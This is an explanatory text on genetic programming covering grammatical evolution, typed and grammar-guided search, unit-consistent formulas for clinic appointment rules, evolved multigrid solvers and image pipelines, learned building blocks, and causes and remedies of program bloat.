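In 1998 Conor Ryan, J. J. Collins and Michael O'Neill introduced grammatical evolution, which stores each program as a list of integers instead of a tree. Each integer selects a grammar rule. The system finds the leftmost symbol that still needs replacing, numbers its options from 0, divides the next integer by the number of options, and uses the remainder to choose. With the grammar above, the list 6, 5, 3, 8, 4 gives y+x:

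| Integer | Leftmost symbol | Remainder | Choice | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | E (3 options) | 0 | E+E | E+E |
| 5 | E (3 options) | 2 | V | V+E |
| 3 | V (2 options) | 1 | y | y+E |
| 8 | E (3 options) | 2 | V | y+V |
| 4 | V (2 options) | 0 | x | y+x |

Because the programs are lists of integers, crossover can cut two lists anywhere and join the pieces, and mutation can replace any integer with any other. Neither has to check types or symbols. To evolve programs in another language, the user supplies another grammar without changing the search.

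Now suppose a mutation changes the first integer from 6 to 8. Dividing 8 by 3 leaves 2, so E becomes V straight away. The system now uses the next integer, 5, to choose between x and y instead of between three kinds of expression. Dividing 5 by 2 leaves 1, so the program shrinks to y, and the system never reads 3, 8 or 4.

An integer's meaning depends on the integers before it. In the original list, 5 meant "use a variable here", but after the mutation it means "y". A change near the start of the list can alter the meaning of every later integer, while a change at the end affects only the last choice. Ványi and Zvada note that changing even one bit can give a completely different program. In this example, 6 is 110 in binary, and flipping its first bit gives 010, or 2, which also reduces the program to y.

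An early change can also leave the program unfinished. If 5 becomes 3, the first three integers all choose E+E, and the list runs out at x+E+E+E. Grammatical evolution systems usually reread the list from the start, but that does not help here because every pass adds more Es than it removes. The system has to stop after a set number of passes and give the program a very bad score.

The next table shows what happens to y+x when a random value replaces one integer, if all remainders are equally likely:

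| Integer replaced | Still y+x | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 3 | y\*x (1 in 3), y (1 in 3) |
| 5 | 1 in 3 | never finishes (2 in 3) |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | x+x (1 in 2) |
| 8 | 1 in 3 | never finishes (2 in 3) |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | y+y (1 in 2) |

Some changes do nothing, some alter a single symbol and others destroy the program. This is a problem because evolution depends on children resembling their parents. If a good program's children are mostly unrelated to it, choosing good parents is little better than trying programs at random. Replacing one branch of a derivation tree, by contrast, leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

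The unfinished programs are partly due to the grammar. Two of the three options for E replace it with two Es. If the system made every choice with a fresh random integer, half of all derivations would never end. Let q be the probability that an E eventually becomes finished text. It becomes a V with probability 1/3 and then always finishes. Otherwise, both new Es must finish. So q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², and the smaller solution, which is the correct one for this kind of process, is 1/2. Listing V twice among the options, so that it is chosen half the time, raises q to 1. This changes the search considerably, even though both grammars describe the same formulas.

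### Grammar symbols as types

If a grammar has a different symbol for each type, it can enforce the types too. This grammar produces the same programs as the signatures for "if", "less" and "add":

```
Num   ::=  if(Bool, Num, Num)  |  add(Num, Num)  |  x  |  y
Bool  ::=  less(Num, Num)
```

A condition must come from Bool, and Bool has only one rule, so a number can never become a condition. Ványi and Zvada show how to translate any set of ordinary function signatures into such a grammar by turning each type into a symbol and each function into a rule that lists its input types. The search must then change programs only at symbols that stand for types.

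People also translate in the other direction, from grammars to types. *Towards a more efficient representation of imputation operators in TPOT* (2018), a paper on a system that evolves machine-learning pipelines, calls strongly typed GP a straightforward way to implement a grammar.

The two methods are not quite equivalent. The grammars used above are context-free, meaning that a symbol's options never depend on its surroundings. Fonseca and Poças (2023) proved in *Comparing the expressive power of Strongly-Typed and Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* that every context-free grammar has an exact equivalent in typed GP, but some typed systems have no equivalent context-free grammar.

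One example is a program that must be a pair of equal numbers, such as (2, 2) or (5, 5). In a typed system, the user can define a building block that takes one number and writes it twice. A grammar rule such as Pair ::= (Number, Number) expands the two symbols independently, so it also allows (2, 5). For a small range, the user could write one rule for each pair, but no finite list of such rules covers every number.

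An attribute grammar can rule out invalid programs. Its symbols carry extra information, such as the value of a number, and its rules can test that information. One rule might accept a pair only if the two values are equal. Another might accept an array access only if the index is smaller than the array's size. Fonseca and Poças show that attribute grammars can express everything their typed system can, and more, because a test can be any computation.

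They also conclude that types and ordinary grammars are equivalent in practice when the evolved programs are in a full programming language, and they advise using whichever is more convenient. Their proofs compare the restrictions each method can state, but don't show which method finds good programs faster.

### Conditions, classes and existing code

A refinement type is a type with a condition attached, such as "a whole number from 0 to 200" for a person's age. Espada, Ingelse and colleagues (2022) built refinement types into GeneticEngine in *Data types as a more ergonomic frontend for Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming*. The system uses the condition to generate suitable values directly, instead of generating arbitrary values and rejecting those that fail.

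Espada and colleagues give the example of a pair of whole numbers, i and j, where j must be larger than i. A system that drew both at random from 1 to 10 would have to reject 55% of the pairs. GeneticEngine can instead pick i first and then pick j from the numbers above it. Attribute grammars can state the same condition, but Espada and colleagues note that the usual method abandons a derivation when a condition fails.

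Refinement types could also replace protected division, which returns 1 when the divisor is 0. Suppose a type called Positive contains only numbers above 0, and division accepts only a Positive as its divisor. Positive constants qualify, as do sums and products of Positive values, but differences don't because they might be 0 or negative. The search could then never build x / (x − x), and the division sign would keep its ordinary meaning for the reader. However, this restriction would also rule out a / (b − c) even when b is always larger than c, unless the user added a building block for that difference.

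In GeneticEngine, the grammar is ordinary Python code. Espada and colleagues give the example of a dataset where some columns contain single numbers and others contain vectors. The user defines two general classes, Real and Vector, which act as grammar symbols, and then a specific class for each option. "Average" belongs to Real and has one field, a Vector. "RealSum" also belongs to Real and has two fields, both Real. To build a Real, the system picks one of Real's classes at random, then builds a value for each of its fields in the same way.

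Defining a grammar as classes lets programmers check it with their usual tools. Before a run starts, a type checker can find mistakes such as a rule that adds a word to a number. In a grammar written as text, the same mistake goes unnoticed until the search uses the rule, possibly many generations into the run.

Espada and colleagues compared GeneticEngine with PonyGE2, a Python system that reads text grammars, on five tasks with 30 random starting points each. Over a fixed number of generations, GeneticEngine was not slower overall, and on a classification task it took less than half the time. When each system ran for one minute, they generally reached about the same fitness. So the more convenient notation did not slow the system down. But both systems restricted the search, and the comparison included no untyped system, so the results don't show how much the restrictions helped.

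*Code Building Genetic Programming* (Pantridge, 2020) uses reflection, a feature that lets a program inspect other code, to find the functions and data types in an existing codebase. The search connects them into a graph of function calls, which the system can translate into source code. An evolved program can therefore use a company's own "Customer" or "Invoice" type, rather than only numbers and truth values.

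*DALex* (2024), a paper about choosing parents, describes one version of the system. Evolution varies a flat list of instructions, which the system turns into a program in Push, the stack language, and then into a graph. A value can go into a function only if its type is the required one or a special case of it, such as a whole number where a number is required. Later versions also infer undeclared types. If "prices" is a list of numbers and "round" turns a number into a whole number, the system can work out that applying "round" to every price gives a list of whole numbers.

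*DALex* says such programs promise to be more interpretable because their structure resembles that of human code. This is plausible, but only a test with readers could confirm it.

### What a valid program can still get wrong

Types don't prevent every run-time error. Matrix inversion takes a matrix and returns a matrix, but some matrices have no inverse. Montana left this operation unprotected and had the system trap and report the error. A type for invertible matrices would prevent the error, but checking whether an evolved expression belongs to that type is much harder than checking whether it is a matrix.

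Types usually don't prevent endless loops either. A loop that runs "while x is less than y" has a valid Bool as its condition, but it never stops if x starts below y and the loop changes neither.

Some typed languages guarantee that every program ends. Binard (2009), in *Abstraction-Based Genetic Programming*, based a GP system on one of them, System F. However, no language with this guarantee can express every computation. Most systems use a simpler method and stop any program that exceeds a time limit.

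Well-typed programs can also contain pointless tests. Of the 182 programs counted earlier, 144 have an "if" at the top. In half of these, the condition is less(x, x) or less(y, y), which is never true, so the program always takes the same branch. In another 16, the condition is sensible but both branches give the same result. So 88 of the 182 programs, almost half, contain a test that makes no difference and wastes the reader's time, even though the programs are short and legal.

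Types exclude meaningless programs only if the user makes them specific enough. If age, income and temperature all have the type Num, the system will allow programs that add them together. The 2019 paper on experimental physics criticises earlier work for using a "universal" grammar, which listed the operators but did not restrict which variables they could apply to. The grammar with E and V has the same weakness, since it guarantees that a formula is syntactically valid but not that it makes sense.

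### Do the rules block useful programs?

Evolution often reaches a good program through a series of mediocre ones, so a rule against invalid programs may remove a stepping stone. The small language with "if", "less" and "add" shows how this can happen. Suppose the search is looking for the smaller of x and y, and its best program so far is simply y. An untyped system could reach the target like this:

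```
y
if(y, y, y)
if(less(x, y), y, y)
if(less(x, y), x, y)
```

The two programs in the middle also return y, so they score as well as the original and can survive until the last change. Typed GP forbids if(y, y, y) because y is not a truth value, so it has to insert a complete "if", with a proper condition, in one step.

That step is larger but not rare, because ordinary mutation replaces whole branches. Mutation could turn y into if(less(x, x), x, y), which still returns y, and changing one leaf then gives the answer. The types rule out the path with the smallest steps, but evolution can still reach the answer this way.

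Type rules sometimes also exclude the program the search is looking for. Where "true" counts as 1, add(x, less(x, y)) adds 1 to x whenever x is smaller than y. No well-typed program of any size can do this with the same building blocks, because they include no constants. If the user adds the constant 1, the typed system can build if(less(x, y), add(x, 1), x), which is longer than the untyped version but can be read without knowing how the system stores truth values.

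Evidence from real searches is mixed. Craine and Porter's search for a faster hash function improved greatly once they fixed the program's structure. *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Schmitt, 2023) gives an example of a strict grammar that still left room for discovery. Multigrid methods solve the equations of physics by moving between coarse and fine grids, and they work well only if their steps are in a suitable order. Schmitt wrote a grammar of the known steps and let GP arrange them. Some of the evolved methods solved a very difficult version of the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, on which all the known multigrid cycles failed. He could also translate the methods into readable form to study what was new about them.

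*Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair for Learning Interpretable Appointment Scheduling* (2025) reports that strongly typed GP performs worse than weakly typed GP when the types are physical units. It attributes this to the type restrictions, which often prevent crossover and mutation from finding a valid combination. One earlier system allowed so few units that it had to leave out squares and square roots. The paper also reports that grammars for units become very complicated, tend to start the search with very deep trees, and need balancing by hand.

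These problems should be worst when there are many types. Three quarters of the swaps between the two example parents were legal, but those parents used only numbers and truth values. With dozens of types, most branches of one parent could be legally swapped with few or no branches of the other. Weakly typed search avoids this by allowing type mismatches during the run and counting them against a program's fitness. Invalid programs can then lead to better ones, but the user must check that the final program is valid.

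## Choosing building blocks that people understand

Types or a grammar let a user control how building blocks combine, but the user has to choose the blocks first. That choice largely determines who can read the finished program. The blocks must be sufficient, meaning that some combination of them expresses a good solution. They should also be familiar to the intended reader, and there must be few enough of them to keep the search manageable, but these three aims often conflict.

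A doctor's appointment book gives a small example. Suppose that M is the average length of a consultation in minutes and that the patients have numbers i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A rule from 1952 gives the first two patients the same starting time, so that the doctor is not left idle if one is absent, and then books one patient every M minutes. Here is the rule in two vocabularies:

```
Bare arithmetic:    (i − 1 + sqrt((i − 1) * (i − 1))) * M / 2
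Domain functions:   start_together(2), then one_every(M)
```

Both versions produce the same timetable. In the first, the square root of the square removes any minus sign, so the bracket is 0 for patients 0 and 1, and the others follow at M, 2M, 3M and so on. This version contains only school arithmetic, but most people would have to try some numbers to find out what it does, whereas a receptionist could follow the second version at once.

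The second vocabulary cannot describe every good timetable, though. Earlier research on scheduling found that in the best timetables, the gaps between patients often widen towards the middle of the session and narrow again at the end. No combination of "start_together" and "one_every" with a fixed M can produce that pattern, so a designer who offered only those two blocks would get readable rules but miss the better ones.

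Adding more blocks makes the search larger. In *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evolved appointment rules from nine kinds of leaf, including the patient's number i, the number of patients P, and the mean M and standard deviation V of the consultation length. They left out the length of the session because it is P × M, and the coefficient of variation because it is V / M. A formula with three two-input functions has four leaves. Their set has six such functions, so there are 6³ × 9⁴, or about 1.4 million, ways to fill a tree of one particular shape. Including the two redundant variables would have raised this to 6³ × 11⁴, or about 3.2 million.

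However, V / M is a worse notation for readers who think in coefficients of variation. One of the evolved rules that Zhang and colleagues print uses the coefficient's usual name, CV, so they evidently put it back when they simplified the rule. Searching with a small vocabulary and printing the result in a larger one is a sensible compromise.

### Why minutes and patients do not add up

Ordinary genetic programming can propose the formula M + P, which adds the length of a consultation to the number of patients. With 21-minute consultations and ten patients, the formula gives 31, which looks like a reasonable number of minutes. If the clinic recorded time in hours, the same formula would give 0.35 + 10, or 10.35 hours. A patient's appointment can't depend on whether the receptionist writes minutes or hours, so nobody could explain this rule, even if it scored well on data in minutes.

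Keijzer and Babovic introduced a unit-aware form of GP in 1999. Each variable has a list of exponents, one for each basic unit. *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Dimensionally-Aware Genetic Programming Featuring Feynman Equations* (2020) uses length, time, mass, temperature and electric potential, in that order. A distance is [1, 0, 0, 0, 0], and an acceleration, in metres per second squared, is [1, −2, 0, 0, 0]. Multiplication adds two lists, division subtracts one from the other, and a square root halves every exponent. Addition, subtraction, maximum and minimum require two identical lists.

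In the clinic, time is the only unit, so each list has a single number, which is 1 for M and V and 0 for i and P. Multiplying adds the numbers, so i × M has 0 + 1 = 1 and is a time. The sum i + M is an error because i has 0 and M has 1.

### Forbidding, penalising and repairing bad sums

A grammar that forbids inconsistent units needs a separate symbol for every combination of units. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* describes a search for the law that governs a spring and a damper side by side. The search allows exponents from −2 to 2 for mass, length and time, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 symbols and a grammar of about 515 k, presumably kilobytes. *DISCOVER* (2026), a tool for symbolic regression, instead tracks units while building each formula and excludes inconsistent formulas early.

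Some weakly typed searches discourage unit errors by adding a penalty to a formula's error score, and others by producing several children and keeping the one with the fewest unit errors. In *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation*, Reissmann, Fang and colleagues (2024) object that the penalty needs tuning for each problem and can eliminate promising formulas early in a run.

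They prefer to repair formulas with inconsistent units rather than reject them. In their example, the target is the force on an electric charge q in a field E, which is q × E. A mutation turns the correct formula (1 × q) × E into (1 + q) × E, which adds a pure number to a charge. Rejecting the new formula would throw away one that is a single symbol from the answer. Their system works backwards from the required units to find which units a branch should have returned, then inserts a ready-made branch with those units.

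Some researchers assign units only after the search. *Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression for Predicting the Glass Transition Temperature* (2026) describes a search without unit constraints, after which the researchers revised the formulas by hand and reinterpreted plain constants as physical quantities. This can make the units of almost any sum consistent. For example, M + 3i is a valid time if the 3 means "three minutes per patient". The formula is only as meaningful as that constant, and whoever assigns the units has to justify that interpretation.

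### Seven searches for a clinic timetable

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these strategies. They simulated 24 clinics, each with a session of three and a half hours and 10 or 20 patients. The clinics differed in their rates of no-shows and walk-ins, and in how much consultation length varied. They scored each rule by adding the average patient's wait, the doctor's idle time per patient, and one and a half times the overtime per patient, so lower scores were better. Each evaluation averaged the results of 15,000 simulated sessions, and they ran each method 30 times per clinic.

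Their own method lets crossover and mutation combine anything, then repairs each formula. An optimisation program looks for the set of replacements with the lowest total penalty that makes the units consistent without changing the shape of the tree. A change to the top node has a penalty of 1, a change one level down has a penalty of 1/2, and so on, because changes near the top usually matter more.

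The formula M + i, for example, should return a time, but i is not a time. The program could change the + to ×, with a penalty of 1, or replace i with a time such as V, with a penalty of 1/2. It makes the repair with the lower penalty, which produces M + V. This gives every patient the same appointment time, whereas M × i would have spaced the appointments evenly. Repair guarantees correct units but not a good formula, so the formula must still be evaluated during selection.

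These are the averages over all 24 clinics. The mismatch column adds up the differences in units within a rule, so 0 means full consistency, and size is the number of nodes:

| Method | Treatment of unit errors | Cost | Mismatch | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GP | ignores them | 20.27 | 3.20 | 32.1 |
| Culling | keeps the most consistent of several children | 20.30 | 3.14 | 34.5 |
| Constrained GP | adds a penalty | 20.37 | 2.50 | 29.5 |
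| Multi-objective GP | makes consistency a second goal | 20.56 | 0.31 | 14.4 |
| Strongly typed GP | forbids them | 20.67 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Grammar-guided GP | forbids them | 21.06 | 0 | 104.8 |
| Repair | corrects them | 20.29 | 0 | 34.1 |

Repair achieved full consistency with only slightly larger rules and longer runs than standard GP. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it enlarged the rules, but the average increase was about two nodes, which is small compared with the variation between runs. It added about ten seconds to a 51-second run.

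Forbidding unit errors had much greater drawbacks. The grammar produced rules of 105 nodes, more than three times the size of the standard ones, because its derivations reached leaves less often. Those rules had consistent units, but few people would read one, and on average they performed worse than the best hand-designed rule, which scored 20.82 (lower is better). A ban can still help in other searches. Reissmann and colleagues cite a neural-network-guided search by Tenachi and colleagues in which forbidding unit errors roughly tripled the rate of finding the right formula.

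In Zhang and colleagues' results, the best hand-made rule is ahead in four of the 24 clinics, although they claim that their evolved rules beat the hand-made ones in every clinic. All four clinics have 20 patients and fairly or highly variable consultations. On average, the repaired rules beat the best hand-made rule by 2.6%.

The multi-objective rules deserve more attention than the study gives them. They had fewer than half as many nodes as the repaired rules and performed only 1.4% worse. Their average mismatch of 0.31 suggests that most had no unit errors, and a user could discard the rest. A clinic that wants to understand its timetable may be better off with these rules.

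### Correct units, puzzling formula

Zhang and colleagues print a simplified version of their best rule for a clinic with ten patients, 21-minute consultations of highly variable length, and no walk-ins or no-shows:

```
appointment time = (i − CR) * M + (min(0.2 * CR * i², 0.8) − 0.2) * M
```

CR is the cost ratio, which sets how much the doctor's time matters relative to the patients' time. Subtracting it from a patient's number makes no sense, but the unit check allows it because neither quantity has a unit. CR was always 0.1 in these simulations, so the search probably used it just as a small constant. If a clinic later changed its cost ratio, its appointments would shift for no reason.

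With 0.1 in place of CR, the rule becomes M × (i − 0.3 + min(0.02i², 0.8)), and a patient whose calculated time is negative is scheduled at 0. The gaps between appointments start at 15 minutes, rise to 22 and then to 26, and end at 21. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern of widening and narrowing gaps, and the search produced it without a building block for it.

Even so, the rule is easy to misread. Only the first gap is shorter than M, though Zhang and colleagues say that the gaps are shorter for patients numbered below 4. Patients 1 to 3 do come earlier than they would with equal spacing, but the gaps between them are already longer than M.

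A designer could make the units stricter by treating "patient" as a unit and M as minutes per patient. Then i × M is still a time, and i − CR becomes an error. But i² × M, the term that produces the widening gaps, would also be an error unless its constant had its own unit.

### Solvers built from standard numerical steps

Building blocks can be much larger than an addition sign. In Schmitt's multigrid solvers, each block is a complete numerical procedure that specialists already know by name. The solver starts from a rough guess at the solution on a fine grid. A smoothing step removes the jagged part of the error. A coarse-grid correction estimates the rest of the error on a coarser grid, which takes less computation, and adds the estimate to the solution. Each step also has a factor that sets how much it changes the solution.

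Textbooks arrange these steps in fixed patterns. A V-cycle goes down through the grids to the coarsest and back up once, and a W-cycle visits the coarse grids more often. Both normally repeat the same smoothing step with the same factor. Schmitt's grammar lets the search choose every step and factor separately. Schmitt, Kuckuk and Köstler had already used this approach in *Optimizing Geometric Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Computation* (2019) to beat common V- and W-cycles on the equation for steady heat flow.

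Schmitt later ran ten searches for cycles that would speed up another solver on the Helmholtz equation of waves, which becomes harder to solve as the wavenumber rises and the waves get shorter. At a wavenumber of 320, nine of the ten searches produced a cycle faster than the best textbook one, and the best all-round cycle took 28 seconds instead of 35. At 640, where all the textbook cycles failed, cycles from six of the ten searches reached a solution within the limit of 20,000 iterations, even though the searches had never used a wavenumber above 320.

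Schmitt's diagrams show that the six successful cycles did most of their smoothing on the intermediate grids, averaging 5.5 steps on the third-finest grid and 1.2 on the finest. They also split the usual single correction into several. The simplest cycle added only two such corrections to a structure like a V-cycle.

Because the building blocks are familiar, a specialist can read what these programs do, but why they work is less clear. In *Evolving Algebraic Multigrid Methods Using Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming*, Parthasarathy, Mitchell and Köstler (2024) applied the same grammar to a related family of solvers. In a test on growing problem sizes, their evolved cycles were almost twice as fast as the V-cycle that scaled best. They say they have not analysed why the new structures are efficient, or whether the steps, the factors or the order matters most.

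### Image pipelines built from known filters

*Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation* (Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) introduces Kartezio, which outlines cells and tumours in microscope images. It uses Cartesian GP with up to 30 nodes and a library of 42 standard image operations, such as blurring, edge detection and filling holes. The user fixes the first and last steps, and the last is often "watershed", a well-known method of separating objects that touch.

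The team compared Kartezio with three neural networks, StarDist, Mask R-CNN and Cellpose, on 11 test images of nerve cells, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The networks had trained on 89 images. On average, Kartezio matched StarDist after training on three images and Mask R-CNN after six. Its best score was 0.89, against 0.91 for Cellpose, the strongest network. The 0.89 overstates Kartezio's performance because it is the best of many runs on the test images, but Kartezio needed impressively little training data.

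In a second test, on tissue from melanoma patients, Kartezio clearly beat Cellpose's general-purpose version, which scored 0.605. This comparison was less even because Kartezio, unlike the general-purpose network, had trained on 12 images from the same collection. One of the evolved pipelines used only four functions before the watershed step and processed an image in a hundredth of a second.

For a third task, outlining whole tumours, the team explained the best pipeline step by step. It subtracts each pixel's hue from its saturation, which removes immune cells and some surrounding tissue. It then blurs the result, finds edges and highlights small dark objects. Separately, it uses brightness to mark the general area of interest. It keeps only the regions found by both calculations, fills the holes and smooths the outline.

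An image analyst could follow this pipeline and remove a step to see what changes. But the intended users are clinicians, who may not know what a "morphological black hat" filter does, and the team's explanation doesn't show that clinicians can read the pipeline. *Defining the boundaries* (2023), a review of methods for finding cells in images, calls the pipelines fully interpretable, but Cortacero and colleagues warn that other pipelines may be less intuitive, especially with a larger library or more nodes.

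They also averaged the outputs of 100 pipelines, which scored 0.90 on the tumour task, compared with 0.89 for the best single pipeline. Fully understanding the averaged result would require reading all 100 pipelines.

A simpler structure is easier to read but can do less. *Optimization of Precipitate Segmentation Through Linear Genetic Programming of Image Processing* (2026) describes pipelines in which every operation takes one image and returns one image, so any sequence of operations is valid and the reader follows a single chain. But such a chain cannot calculate two maps separately and then combine them, as the best tumour pipeline did.

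### Blocks that the search makes for itself

If a useful block is missing, the search may be able to create it. Koza's automatically defined functions are small trees that evolve alongside the main program, which can call them like built-in functions. Here is a program that uses the blocks "if" and "less" from the previous section, with a third variable, z:

```
f(a, b)  =  if(less(a, b), a, b)
main     =  f(f(x, y), z)
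```

The program returns the smallest of x, y and z. It has 11 nodes, counting the body of f once, and would have 16 without the function. An improvement to f also takes effect everywhere the program calls it.

DreamCoder, a later system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, builds one library of functions for many tasks. It writes programs with the help of a neural network instead of evolving them. After solving a batch of problems, it looks for fragments that would shorten the solutions if they became functions, and adds them to the library for the next batch. From list tasks, it learned functions that a programmer recognises as "keep the items that meet a condition" and "find the largest item".

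People supplied those descriptions, and not every learned block has one. A reasonable test is to give the block a name, hide its contents, and ask a reader to predict its output for new inputs. The function f passes under the name "smaller of". Now consider this one:

```
g(a, b)  =  if(less(a, b), add(a, b), a)
```

The function g(a, b) returns a + b when a is smaller than b, and a otherwise. That description just repeats the code, and no shorter one comes to mind. A program that calls g five times is shorter than one that writes out its code five times, but the reader has to remember an arbitrary rule.

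Kartezio's pipelines contain examples of both kinds. Cortacero and colleagues propose counting how often filters occur together and turning the frequent groups into new functions. In their best tumour pipeline, a Gaussian blur comes immediately before a Laplacian edge filter. This pair would make a good block because image analysts use it so often that it already has a name, "Laplacian of Gaussian".

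"Remove immune cells" is a fair name for subtracting hue from saturation in those images, where a purple stain marks the cells. With other stains, the same subtraction would do something else and the name would be wrong. A learned block therefore needs testing on data from outside the task that produced it. Frequency and brevity are the usual reasons for adding a block to a library, but they do not guarantee that it has a meaning.

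### Has the designer already done the hard part?

The studies partly support the objection that if people must supply 42 carefully chosen filters, they have solved most of the problem before the search begins. Cortacero and colleagues say that choosing the library takes specific expertise, and adding the watershed step by hand significantly improved their scores with two of the three image formats they tried. Zhang and colleagues gave every rule the form "something times M, plus a correction", which they copied from rules that people had designed.

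How much the search adds varies widely. In the clinics, the average cost is 21.90 when patients are booked at equal intervals, 20.82 with the best hand-made rule and 20.29 with the repaired rules, so people had found about two thirds of the improvement without evolution. In Schmitt's hardest Helmholtz problem, specialists had all the blocks, but none of the standard arrangements worked. A stricter test would give random search and a human expert the same blocks and time as the evolutionary search.

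A good library is also reusable. Cortacero and colleagues used the same 42 functions and settings for four tasks, from particles far smaller than a cell to tumours about a centimetre across. For a new task, the user only had to outline some examples and choose the fixed steps, which is much less work than designing each pipeline by hand.

An evolved program is readable only if the designer supplies blocks that people already understand. This limits where the method can work. Kartezio could combine filters for edges, blobs and holes that analysts had spent decades developing. No comparable set of named steps exists for recognising a face or a sarcastic remark, so a designer would have to use blocks so small that the finished program would probably be unreadable.

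## Why evolved programs grow, and how they are shortened

The formula (x + 1) + 0 \* (x \* x \* x) has eleven nodes, but it always returns x + 1, which needs only three. Everything after the second plus sign is inert code, which does not affect a program's output. Researchers often call such code an intron. An instruction is also inert if it never runs because it follows a test that is never true.

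Much of the bloat in evolved programs, meaning growth without a matching gain in fitness, is inert code. The rest is code that does its job in a roundabout way, such as x + x + x + x − x instead of 3 \* x. Bloat uses memory and computing time and makes programs hard to read. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon predicted that program size would eventually grow with the square of the number of generations, so a run twice as long would give programs four times as large. Growth had been slower than that over the first fifty generations, but in runs of up to 600 generations it reached the quadratic rate on problems with continuous values.

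### Why programs grow

Inert code may protect a program from crossover, which more often harms a program than improves it. In the formula above, five of the eleven nodes belong to x \* x \* x. If crossover replaces a branch at any of those five, the output stays the same, because zero times anything is zero. If those five nodes grew to 94, the formula would have 100 nodes and 94% of crossovers would be harmless, so it would leave more good descendants than plain x + 1. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this idea to Andrew Singleton.

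Another explanation is that any given behaviour can be produced by more long programs than short ones. For example, among programs that contain only +, x and 0, one program with a single node returns x, as do two with three nodes (x + 0 and 0 + x), six with five nodes and 184,756 with 21 nodes. Once a search has found a program that returns x and cannot find anything better, it drifts among programs with the same score, most of which are long.

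Crossover and selection together can also make programs grow. The hand-worked example in the first section crossed x\*x + 1, which has five nodes, with x + 1, which has three. If the two parents had swapped branches, they would have produced the perfect seven-node child and a second child that was only x, with a total error of 7.5. The average size would still be four nodes, but selection would keep the large child and discard the small one.

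All of these explanations depend on selection. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) tested this by comparing runs with and without selection by fitness, using programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail. They concluded that selection causes the growth.

Inert code does not seem to be necessary for growth. Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, stopped one kind of inert code from spreading, and the trees still grew. In *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003), he proposed that changes far from the top of a tree do less damage. Larger trees have more nodes there, so they would be harder to damage even if all of their code mattered.

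Soule and Heckendorn (2002), in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, found that adding single-node mutations made programs grow more. Protection can explain this result, because being hard to damage is more useful when there are more mutations. The abundance of long programs cannot easily explain it, because single-node mutations do not change a program's size. The evidence therefore suggests that large programs survive mainly because they are robust, and that inert code is only one source of robustness.

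### Limits and penalties during the run

The simplest remedy is a limit on depth or on the number of nodes. Cartesian GP has a built-in limit because its list of integers has a fixed length, as *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) points out. But a limit does not remove the inert code that fits within it. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs that find a number in a sorted list. They set a maximum depth of ten, and the successful programs still had up to 244 nodes.

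Parsimony pressure subtracts a constant times a program's size from its fitness. If fitness is an error, where lower is better, the system adds the penalty instead. The table applies this to five formulas for the hand-worked problem, whose data come from x\*x + x + 1:

| Formula | Nodes | Error | Score, constant 0 | Score, constant 0.1 | Score, constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((x + 1)\*x + 1)\*1 | 9 | 0 | **0** | 0.9 | 9 |
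| (x + 1)\*x + 1 | 7 | 0 | **0** | **0.7** | 7 |
| x\*x + 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 8 |
| x + 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | **4** |

Without a penalty, the two perfect formulas tie. A constant of 0.1 breaks the tie in favour of the shorter one. A constant of 1 is too large, because above 0.5 the best score goes to the formula "1", which does not use x.

The right constant depends on the scale of the errors. If the data were in centimetres instead of metres, the constant would need to be 100 times larger to have the same effect. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), which describes a system that creates new columns for tables of data, tries six constants from 0.005 to 0.05 and keeps the one with the lowest error on a validation set. The constant with the lowest error may not give the most readable formula. The best constant may also change during a run, according to *Avoiding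 the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*.

### Selecting for accuracy and simplicity together

A system can avoid choosing a constant by treating accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and looking for the Pareto front. A program is on the front if no other program is at least as good on both goals and better on one. In the table, the front consists of 1, x + 1 and (x + 1)\*x + 1. The formula x\*x + 1 is not on it because x + 1 is both shorter and more accurate.

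After the run, the user can compare the formulas on the front and decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra nodes. Parsimony pressure can miss some of these formulas. In the table, x + 1 beats the seven-node formula only if the constant is above 0.625, and it beats the formula "1" only if the constant is below 0.25, so no constant would make x + 1 the winner.

But the best one-node program is always on the front, even if it predicts badly, so the search can spend much of its time on trivial formulas.

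### Replacing the population with probabilities

The method in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* gives each option in the grammar a weight, which starts at 1. In every generation, it builds 500 new programs, choosing options in proportion to their weights. It uses no crossover and carries no programs over to the next generation. It multiplies an option's weight by 1.001 for each of the two best programs that contains the option, and divides it by 1.001 for each of the two worst that does. It also makes small random changes to the weights. An option that was always in both of the best programs and neither of the worst would double its weight in about 350 generations.

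When the new method was run on the spring and damper law from the previous section, the average program size stayed almost constant. In ordinary GP, it fell at first and then rose exponentially. With separate weights for each level of the tree, the new method found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs, each with two million evaluations. It never found the exact law with a single set of weights.

In the ordinary GP runs, the best program was very small, although most programs in the population were very large. So bloat does not always affect the program the user receives, but it still slows the search.

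### Simplifying a finished program

Algebra can shorten many evolved formulas. Here is an example with 17 nodes:

```
17 nodes   (x + 0 * (y + 1)) + (y + (y + y)) * (3 * y)
13 nodes   (x + 0) + (y + (y + y)) * (3 * y)
11 nodes   x + (y + (y + y)) * (3 * y)
 9 nodes   x + (3 * y) * (3 * y)
 7 nodes   x + 9 * (y * y)
```

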